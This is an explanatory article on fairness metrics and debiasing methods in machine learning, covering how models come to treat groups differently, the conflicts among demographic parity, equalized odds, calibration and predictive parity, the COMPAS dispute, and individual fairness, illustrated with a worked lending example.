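# General-purpose fairness metrics and debiasing methods for machine learning, and the "abstraction traps" critique

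## How a trained model comes to treat groups differently

Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use machine learning models to predict what people will do, and rely on those predictions when deciding who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Such a model can serve one group worse than another even if nobody who built it intended that. Members of each group share a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which discrimination is restricted by law or widely considered wrong.

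Computer scientists have developed two kinds of general-purpose tool to address unequal treatment by models. Fairness metrics compare a model's outputs across groups and express the gap as a number. Debiasing methods change the training data, the training procedure or the outputs to reduce that gap. Psychometricians had already begun studying in the 1960s whether educational tests predict performance fairly (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, 2020). The newer aim is to have one toolkit for every kind of decision. In 2019 Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi argued that this generality can make the tools fail because it leaves out the social setting of the decision. They described five such failures, which they called "abstraction traps".

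### From data to decision

A lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay, and it starts from records of past loans. Each record holds features, which are facts the lender had about the borrower when it decided on the loan, such as income, employment and credit history. It also holds a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm then searches for a function that turns features into estimates as close as possible to the labels. This search is called training, and the resulting function is the model. One simple algorithm, least squares, picks the function r that minimises the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all past borrowers, where x stands for a borrower's features and y for the label.

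The model gives each new applicant a score that estimates their chance of repaying. The best possible score would be P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with exactly these features who repay. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), compares this score to a lookup table with one entry for every combination of features. No lender has enough past borrowers to fill in this table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The algorithm has to generalise from past borrowers who are similar but not identical to the applicant, so the score depends heavily on who those borrowers were.

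The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and approving everyone who scores above it. The right threshold depends on the cost of approving someone who defaults and the cost of rejecting someone who would repay. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default loses it two. An applicant who repays with probability p then brings in p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold falls to one half.

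Real systems are more complicated. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations, describes a three-stage process. The first two stages were screens that included "knockout rules", which automatically rejected some applicants. The third was a risk score, which produced a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. Until 2018, staff could override either part of the recommendation. Earnest paid $2.5 million and denies the allegations, several of which illustrate how group differences get into a model.

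### Where the differences come in

The most straightforward way a model comes to treat groups differently is by learning from labels that record people's past decisions. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on that employer's hiring decisions will learn to rate such graduates lower. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office similarly alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, in whole or in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions that the Office considers arbitrary and unfair.

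Ordinary testing will not expose this prejudice, because developers check a model against the labels on records they held back from training, and those labels reflect the same prejudice. As Barocas (2019) observes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, a model that imitates a biased manager therefore looks like a good model. To correct the labels, the developer would need to know how the rejected candidates would have performed, but there is no record of this because they were never hired.

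Labels can also mislead by measuring something other than what the decision-maker cares about, even when no biased manager wrote them. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but its records show arrests. Suppose 20% of the defendants in each of two groups offend after release, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The labels then show rates of 10% and 5%, so a model that fits them perfectly will rate the first group twice as dangerous as the second, though both offend at the same rate. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar error in a feature used for lending. Credit records include repayments to banks but omit informal loans, which immigrant communities have historically used more, so the records understate how reliably members of those communities repay.

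An employer has to decide what "good employee" means before training can begin, and can't settle the question with data. It might mean high sales, long tenure or favorable appraisals from a supervisor, and Barocas and Selbst note that each definition may affect protected groups differently.

Some labels are missing. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court can observe how defendants behave on release only if it releases them. This is usually called the selective labels problem. Developers can extrapolate from approved applicants to refused ones, but this works badly if the refused applicants had features that hardly any approved applicant shared. Or they can assume that the past refusals were correct, in which case past decisions again serve as labels. Mitchell and colleagues regard such assumptions as convenient for modelling but unlikely to hold.

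A model's estimates are less reliable for small groups. If about half of some type of applicant repays, a lender estimating that rate has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points with data on 2,500 past borrowers, and about twenty with data on 25. When the groups also differ in what predicts success, an algorithm that minimises total error will mostly fit the majority. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm whose few excellent older workers have different credentials from its many excellent younger ones, so the model will learn to value the younger workers' credentials. Coarse features have a similar effect. The reputation of a candidate's university is a weak guide to individual skill, and where a group has had less access to prestigious universities, a model that relies on reputation will overlook more of its able members. Scarce data also makes a trained model harder to check. Ferrara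 (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that in small subgroups, standard metrics frequently flag violations that are essentially noise.

A model can also treat groups differently through proxies, features that stand in for a protected attribute because they correlate with it. The postcode is the classic example in countries with segregated housing. Evolv, which sold a tool for predicting which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It dropped the feature because distance could also track race, according to Barocas and Selbst, while other companies went on using it. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model, a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, included the average loan default rate at the applicant's university. The Massachusetts Attorney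 General's Office alleges that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. A firm can rely on a proxy without knowing it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) point out that when group membership itself helps to predict what the firm wants to know, the firm may see only that a neutral-looking practice produces good results.

A developer could repair all of these defects and still end up with a model that favours one group. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should be. If past exclusion has left one group with lower incomes and savings, its members may really default more often, and an accurate model will predict this. Better data can correct only the statistical bias. Whether a lender should address the societal bias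 is a moral and legal question, and most of the disagreement over fairness metrics starts with it.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help much

Removing race or sex from the features before training, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", guarantees little more than that two applicants who match on every remaining feature get the same score. The model can still treat groups differently because the remaining features usually contain information about race or sex.

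A single feature may reveal almost nothing about a person's group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female, too weak to identify anyone's gender. A whole browsing history can reveal much more, because it combines many such features. As an idealised case, take two groups of equal size and n independent features, each of which follows a normal curve in both groups, with averages d standard deviations apart. The best possible guess at a person's group is then right with probability Φ(d√n / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d = 0.2, one feature gives 54% accuracy, a hundred give 84%, and four hundred give 98%.

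If a protected attribute helps predict the label and the developer deletes it from a rich dataset, a model trained on the remaining features will tend to reconstruct it and make essentially the same predictions as before. The developer can't simply find and delete the proxies too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. The genome encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in the United States, and deleting a short list of genetic markers would not remove that information. Many proxies are also informative in their own right. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to determine how strongly a relevant feature must correlate with a group to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to keep anyway.

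When a model uses only a few carefully chosen features, they may not encode a sensitive attribute well, so deleting that attribute can change the model, though not always for the better. Some medical treatments legitimately vary with race where race correlates with an underlying cause, and ignoring race in those cases can harm patients. In any dataset, deletion doesn't correct prejudiced labels or add data on small groups. It can also leave an organisation unable to check its own results, since comparing outcomes by race requires a record of race.

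### Two legal terms

American law has two concepts of discrimination that recur throughout the technical literature. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, either through a rule that names the attribute or through a neutral-looking rule that someone chose in order to discriminate. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended that result. European law draws a roughly similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

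When a model is involved, a developer must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but take it into account to avoid disparate impact. Cofone calls this conflict a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. It directly affects many debiasing methods because they use the attribute during training, when making decisions, or both.

How far disparate impact applies to American lenders is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal regulation on credit discrimination, amended that regulation with effect from 21 July 2026 and now holds that the federal statute does not authorise disparate impact claims. In *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the law firm Husch Blackwell describes this position as a first in nearly fifty years. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued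 in October to overturn the change, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them.

### One toolkit for every field

Most fairness metrics need little information. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define the whole family as properties of a few variables: the group, the label, the prediction or score and, in some cases, the other features. A computer can check whether a criterion holds from a table with those columns. The metrics are "domain-independent" because the table doesn't need to include what the decision was about, so the same few lines of code run on loans, bail or hiring.

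Mitchell and colleagues write lending and bail decisions in the same notation. In lending, y = 1 means the applicant would repay and d = 1 means the lender grants the loan. In bail, y = 1 means the defendant would be re-arrested and d = 1 means the judge detains the defendant. The formulas are identical, but d = 1 is good for the applicant and bad for the defendant. Whoever runs the code has to supply that knowledge, along with everything else about the setting that the variables leave out.

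Debiasing methods use the same columns and intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training procedure, usually by adding a fairness condition to the quantity the algorithm minimises. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's scores, thresholds or decisions without changing the model.

### A lending example

A small invented example lets us compare the metrics and methods on the same numbers. Groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. A model sorts them into low, middle and high score bands, and the lender approves only the high band.

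| Score band | Share who would repay | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20 | 4 | 40 | 8 | Refuse |
| Middle | 50% | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Refuse |
| High | 80% | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 | Approve |
| Total | | 100 | 56 | 100 | 44 | |

The example leaves out most of the defects described above. The labels are correct and cover refused applicants as well as approved ones, and applicants in the same band are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. The lender applies one threshold to everybody and never looks at group membership. The groups differ only in how their members are spread across the bands. A has twice as many applicants as B in the high band and half as many in the low one. As a result, 56 people in A (56%) and 44 in B (44%) would repay. These percentages are the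 groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group whose label is positive.

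## Group fairness metrics and why they conflict

The lender in this example applies the same threshold to every applicant, yet approves twice as many people from group A as from group B. Whether that is unfair depends on which rates one compares. The five most widely used fairness metrics compare groups, while others are based on pairs of similar individuals or on causes. This lender passes two of the five and fails three.

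In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group and S is the score. As before, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay and D = 1 means the lender approves. For instance, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the share of applicants the lender approves among those in group A who would repay.

### Five metrics

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, holds when the groups have equal selection rates, meaning that the same share of each group receives the favourable decision:

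P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity is meant to detect when a group is excluded from something valuable, whatever the reason. Because Y does not appear in the formula, an auditor can use the metric when labels are missing or reflect a manager's prejudice. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Leaving out Y is also the metric's main weakness. A lender that picked 40 applicants from A carefully and 40 from B at random would achieve parity, even though many of its loans in B would end in default. A lender with perfect foresight would fail, because it would approve 56 people in A and 44 in B.

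Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two metrics that do use the label. Equal opportunity holds when the groups have equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds, or separation, adds the condition that the groups have equal false positive rates:

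P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

With both conditions in place, a lender can't make up for rejecting B's reliable applicants by lending to B's unreliable ones. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, even when base rates differ. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) describes this advantage over demographic parity as the motivation for the metric.

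Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. It holds when a given score corresponds to the same rate of positive labels in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A score that fails this test means different things for different groups. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, fails it with respect to sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score. A judge who read the scores the same way for both sexes would be too harsh on women. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use sex-specific tools to avoid this.

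However, passing the test is a weak guarantee of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by the default rate in their zip code. If Black and White residents of the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But the bank will turn away reliable Black applicants who live in high-default areas, because it ignores the income and credit history that would set them apart.

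Predictive parity applies a similar idea to decisions. It holds when, among those selected, the same share has positive labels in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If 90% of B's approved applicants repaid but only 70% of A's did, one might suspect the lender of demanding stronger evidence from B. Calibrated scores don't guarantee predictive parity. If the lender approved the middle band as well as the high one, 52 of A's 80 approved applicants would repay (65%) and 36 of B's 60 would (60%), even though the scores' calibration would be unchanged.

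### The metrics on the lending example

| Metric | Rate | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio (B to A) | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approved, out of all applicants | 40% (40 of 100) | 20% (20 of 100) | 20 points | 0.50 | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approved, out of those who would repay | 57% (32 of 56) | 36% (16 of 44) | 21 points | 0.64 | No |
| Equalized odds | The rate above, plus approved out of those who would default | 18% (8 of 44) | 7% (4 of 56) | 11 points | 0.39 | No |
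| Calibration | Would repay, within each band | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Would repay, out of those approved | 80% (32 of 40) | 80% (16 of 20) | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Auditors report each metric as a difference, where zero means equality, or as a ratio, where one means equality. The two forms can give different impressions. Approval rates of 40% and 20% differ by 20 percentage points, and rates of 4% and 2% differ by only two, but the ratio is 0.5 in both cases. Ratios also depend on which outcome auditors count. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B, the approval ratio of 0.98 looks close to equality, but B's refusal rate of 4% is twice A's rate of 2%.

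The four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, compares the rates at which groups receive the favourable outcome and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This lender's ratio is 0.5. Even the lender with perfect foresight would fall just below the threshold, at 0.79.

### Why no rule can satisfy them all

A better model would not necessarily remove the conflict in the table. Chouldechova derived an identity that explains why by linking a group's base rate p to its PPV, true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

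Take a group of N people. Of these, pN have positive labels, and the decision-maker selects TPR × pN of them. They make up a share PPV of everyone selected, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV selected people with negative labels. That puts the number of false positives at TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The group contains (1 − p)N people with negative labels, and dividing by this number gives the false positive rate:

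FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A this is (56/44) × (20/80) × (32/56), or 18%, and for group B it is (44/56) × (20/80) × (16/44), or 7%, as in the table.

Now suppose the lender wants the two groups to have the same PPV and the same true positive rate. Everything on the right-hand side is then equal except p/(1 − p), which is 1.27 in A and 0.79 in B. Whatever values the lender picks, A's false positive rate will be 1.62 times B's, unless nobody the lender approves defaults.

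When base rates differ, imperfect decision-makers therefore have to choose which disparity to accept. Chouldechova lists three options: unequal true positive rates, unequal false positive rates, or unequal PPVs with the other two equalised. She thinks the last may be preferable in some cases, because equalising only one error rate can help some people, such as those who would not reoffend, while widening the gap among the rest.

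Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates must differ unless TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the lender is as likely to approve someone who will default as someone who will repay.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that which metrics an accurate model satisfies depends partly on how the data arise. Where groups differ only in how common each set of features is, as in the lending example, an accurate model is calibrated but generally has unequal error rates. Medical tests often reverse this pattern, because the disease causes the symptoms. A test that detects 90% of sick people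 and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in every group satisfies equalized odds. But if half of one group and a tenth of another have the disease, 90% of those who test positive in the first group are ill, compared with 50% in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which applies before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

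- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who receive a score of v, a share v have positive labels. This is slightly stronger than calibration as defined above, because the score must also equal the actual rate.
- Balance for the positive class: people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with negative labels have the same average score in both groups.

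A score can satisfy all three only if the features determine every label with certainty, which allows perfect prediction, or if the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration, which implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members with positive labels. In group A, for example, 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.8 = 56. Let p be the share of the group with positive labels, y the average score of those people, and x the average score of people with negative labels. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so in the lending example x would have to equal both 1.27(1 − y) and 0.79(1 − y). The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The actual scores violate both balance conditions, since people who would repay average 0.65 in A and 0.55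 in B, and people who would default average 0.45 in A and 0.35 in B.

When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everybody the same score would satisfy all three but be useless, while a score that is more informative about one group than the other would not satisfy all three. Accepting approximate equality doesn't remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only in situations close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem holds for any method of producing scores, including human judgement.

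### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers took up a public argument about COMPAS that began in 2016. ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, mostly to decide on release before trial. They checked which of these defendants the police arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk", following the user guide from Northpointe, the company that made the tool.

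In this setting a positive label means a new arrest, and selection is the unfavourable outcome. A false positive is a person whom COMPAS rated higher risk but who had no new arrest. The false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR, is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains the counts behind these figures:

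| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting the difference in base rates, and argued that the relevant test was predictive parity, which the tool roughly satisfies at 63% and 59%.

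Chouldechova's identity shows that both sets of figures can be right. If the PPV and true positive rate stay at the values for White defendants and only the base rate rises, from 39% to 51%, the false positive rate rises from 23% to 38%. If Black defendants had the same error rates as White defendants, a higher-risk rating would mean a 70% chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 59% for a White one. Chouldechova also considers equalising only the false positive rates while holding both PPVs at 59%. COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

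ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the finding on other grounds. Northpointe had objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap in false positive rates widened to threefold. In a regression that adjusted for criminal history, age, sex and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This is evidence of a gap that those variables don't explain, but it can't establish bias by itself, because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers, some of which may predict arrest.

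ProPublica's remaining argument was weaker. It calculated likelihood ratios, TPR/FPR, of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants, and presented them as evidence independent of base rates. But the identity rearranges to TPR/FPR = [(1 − p)/p] × [PPV/(1 − PPV)], so if two groups have equal PPVs, the one with the higher base rate must have the lower ratio. ProPublica also inferred that White defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, which contradicts its own results of 59% for White defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

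*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the overall two-year rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are not good measures of fairness, because they depend on the mix of risks within a group as well as on how the decision-maker treats its members. In the lending example, the gaps in error rates arise only because A has more people in the high band. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore disagree with the many readers who took the impossibility results to mean that society must trade one worthwhile kind of fairness for another.

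Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In law and economics, discrimination usually means holding groups to different standards, which affects people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates average over everyone, including people so far above or below the threshold that no plausible change in the standard would affect them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold for everyone, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available, even if accuracy requires using a protected attribute. If the threshold reflects the true harms and benefits of a decision, moving it for one group makes decisions about that group worse. Their example is Broward County, where the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining anyone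 whose risk is above 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then be to use a threshold of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own conclusion.) Judges would detain some White defendants whose risk did not justify it. They would also release some high-risk Black defendants, and much of the harm from those releases would fall on Black communities.

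A lower false positive rate isn't always an improvement, either. Suppose judges detain 40 of the 100 Black defendants who would not have reoffended. The police then begin arresting Black people for minor drug offences. This adds 100 defendants who would not reoffend, and judges release all of them before trial. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, though nobody is better off and 100 more people have been arrested.

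In another test, Corbett-Davies and Goel made their own risk predictions for Black defendants less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. They measured prediction quality by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC started at 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants did not come from worse predictions. The false positive rates became equal only when AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57.

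*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the paper, concludes that imposing such metrics typically leads to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another available policy does better on every goal being considered.

The experiment with degraded predictions is a good argument against equalising false positive rates alone, but a weaker one against equalized odds. A model with an AUC of 0.57 flags reoffenders only slightly more often than other defendants, so the true positive rates of Black and White defendants would still have been far apart.

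Chouldechova's broader answer is that gaps in error rates do harm even when they have an innocent statistical cause. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating added a year, the COMPAS figures would imply an average of about two and a half extra months for Black defendants who would not reoffend. Chouldechova found that the gap persisted even among people with few prior offences and among those charged with misdemeanours. Kleinberg and colleagues make the moral point that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

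Corbett-Davies and Goel could accept all these numbers, because their claim is about how to interpret a gap in error rates. The gap shows that innocent Black defendants bear more of the tool's mistakes, but not that anyone applied a harsher standard to Black defendants. The disagreement is over whether fairness concerns only the standard or also who bears the errors, and statistics can't resolve that.

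The case for a single threshold also relies on accurate risk estimates, and these estimates come from arrest records. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch one group's offenders more often, a single threshold on estimated risk amounts to two different thresholds on actual risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by it. Biased labels also distort error rates, so they weaken the case for equal error rates too. Of the five metrics, only demographic parity avoids this problem, because it uses no labels.

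Even with perfect data, a single threshold is best only for some decisions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* limits this part of the argument to decisions that have no spillover effects on others and whose costs and benefits people broadly agree on. Diabetes screening meets these conditions, since a clinic could in principle screen every patient who would benefit. Lending may not, since the 2018 paper acknowledges that different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

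Pfohl and colleagues agree that unequal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of unfairness, but they would adjust the comparison instead of abandoning it. In the lending example, an auditor could reweight group B to match A's mix of score bands, counting each low-band applicant as half a person and each high-band applicant as two. B's true and false positive rates become 57% and 18%, the same as A's, so the original gaps came entirely from the mix of applicants. A gap that remained after the adjustment would suggest that the model worked less well for B. The method requires assumptions about why the groups differ, and it can mislead when the data selectively exclude people, as loan records exclude refused applicants.

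### Combinations of attributes and small groups

A model can satisfy a metric for race and for sex separately and still fail badly for a combination of the two. Suppose another lender receives applications from 50 women and 50 men in each of racial groups A and B. It approves 40 of the women in A, 10 of the women in B, 10 of the men in A and 40 of the men in B. The approval rate is 50% for A, for B, for women and for men, so demographic parity holds for both attributes. Yet the lender approves 80% of the women in A and only 20% of the women in B.

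Michael Kearns and co-authors call this problem "fairness gerrymandering". They propose checking a metric across a very large number of subgroups and weighting each violation by the subgroup's size.

Combining attributes quickly produces many small subgroups. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 800 applicants would average 20 per combination. Suppose a lender approves every subgroup at the same underlying rate of 40%, and an auditor flags any subgroup whose observed rate is below four-fifths of that, or 32%. The auditor will flag a subgroup of 20 if the lender approves six or fewer applicants, which has a 25% chance of happening. Across 40 such subgroups, the auditor should expect about ten false alarms. The auditor will also miss some real disparities. If the underlying approval rate for one of these subgroups were only 24%, the lender would still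 have an 18% chance of approving seven or more applicants and avoiding a flag.

When groups are large, a fixed cut-off can miss disparities that are clear in the data. Approval rates of 40% and 34% give a ratio of 0.85, which passes the same test, but with 10,000 people in each group, a six-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Ferrara proposes replacing fixed cut-offs with statistical tests that account for group size. For large groups, the test compares the observed gap with its standard error. For small groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian inference to estimate a range of plausible values for the gap. An auditor can also calculate in advance the smallest disparity that could be detected in a subgroup of a given size. If that figure is 30 percentage points, there could be a gap of 20 points even when the audit finds "no significant disparity".

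## Metrics based on similar individuals and on causes

Group metrics compare averages, so a decision-maker can satisfy one of them while treating particular people arbitrarily. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) mentions firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews, but not whether the firm chose the strongest of them. Such a firm could later cite the weak candidates' failure as a reason to hire fewer people from that group. Two other families of metrics are meant to protect individuals, one by comparing each person with similar people and the other by comparing each person with a hypothetical version of themselves.

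### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. They assume a measure of distance, d(i, j), between any two people i and j. It runs from 0, for people who are alike in every way that matters to the decision, to 1, for people who are entirely different. If M(i) is the probability that the lender approves applicant i, the lender is individually fair when, for every pair of applicants,

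|M(i) − M(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, are at a distance of 0.1. If the lender approves Ana with a probability of 0.8, it must approve Ben with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If it is certain to approve Ana and refuse Ben, the gap is 1, which breaks the condition. Any fixed threshold creates this gap between similar people who fall just on either side of it, so Dwork and colleagues allow lenders to decide partly at random. The lender may choose whichever rule suits it best, as long as the rule meets the condition.

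The lending example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose first that the distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances of repaying. The high and middle bands are then 0.3 apart, but the lender approves everyone in the high band and nobody in the middle one, which violates the condition. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses two, the most profitable rule that meets the condition is to approve 30% of the high band by lottery and refuse everyone else. The lender's expected profit falls from 24 units to 7.2.

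Now suppose the distance between two applicants is 1 if one is above the break-even chance of two-thirds and the other is below it, and 0 otherwise. The lender's original rule is then individually fair, and the lender keeps the whole profit.

### Choosing the similarity measure

Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the measure is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They note that lenders and colleges already use rough measures of this kind, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results.

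In *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) call choosing a distance on ethical grounds "almost as tricky as defining fairness in the first place". The obvious shortcuts don't work. With ordinary geometric distance across all the features, including sex, any smoothly varying model passes, even one that uses sex. Counting two people as similar only when they match on everything except the protected attribute leads back to fairness through unawareness.

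A developer can instead build a distance from relevant features. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) does this for hiring, with components such as the difference in two candidates' experience divided by the largest difference in the dataset. If the largest difference is 20 years, two candidates ten years apart score 0.5 on that component. But a distance based on years of work will also rate a woman who spent five years raising children as different from an equally skilled man who did not.

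Experts could judge the similarity of each pair directly, but 200 applicants make 19,900 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel to rate a small sample of pairs, but acknowledges that no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

### When individual and group fairness conflict

Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest difference in approval rates that individual fairness allows between two groups equals the "earthmover distance" between them. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its mix to match the other's. In the lending example, B's mix would match A's if a fifth of B's applicants moved from the low band to the high one. If distance is the difference in repayment chances, each of them moves 0.6, so approval rates can differ by at most 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. Under the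 break-even measure, each moves a distance of 1, so the limit is 20 points, which equals the gap the lender produces. Individual fairness therefore guarantees something close to demographic parity only if the two groups are close together under the chosen measure.

When the similarity metric places two groups far apart, individual and group fairness usually conflict. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that pursue both and explains why they conflict. If a model's predictions differ between groups, a developer who adjusts them as little as possible to reach demographic parity must adjust them differently for each group. Two people from different groups with the same features and original prediction then get different results.

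For example, the lender could approve 30% of each group by accepting 30 of A's 40 high-band applicants, all 20 of B's, and 10 of B's middle-band applicants. A high-band applicant would have a 75% chance of a loan in A and a 100% chance in B. A rule that ignored group membership could equalise the approval rates only by approving low-band applicants as often as high-band ones.

According to the review, the conflict also arises when developers intervene earlier and persists when they require only approximate fairness. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as predictions that already have the same distribution in both groups. The review also suggests that individual fairness can produce group fairness when groups occupy well-separated regions of the feature space. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, which allows larger gaps between groups that are further apart.

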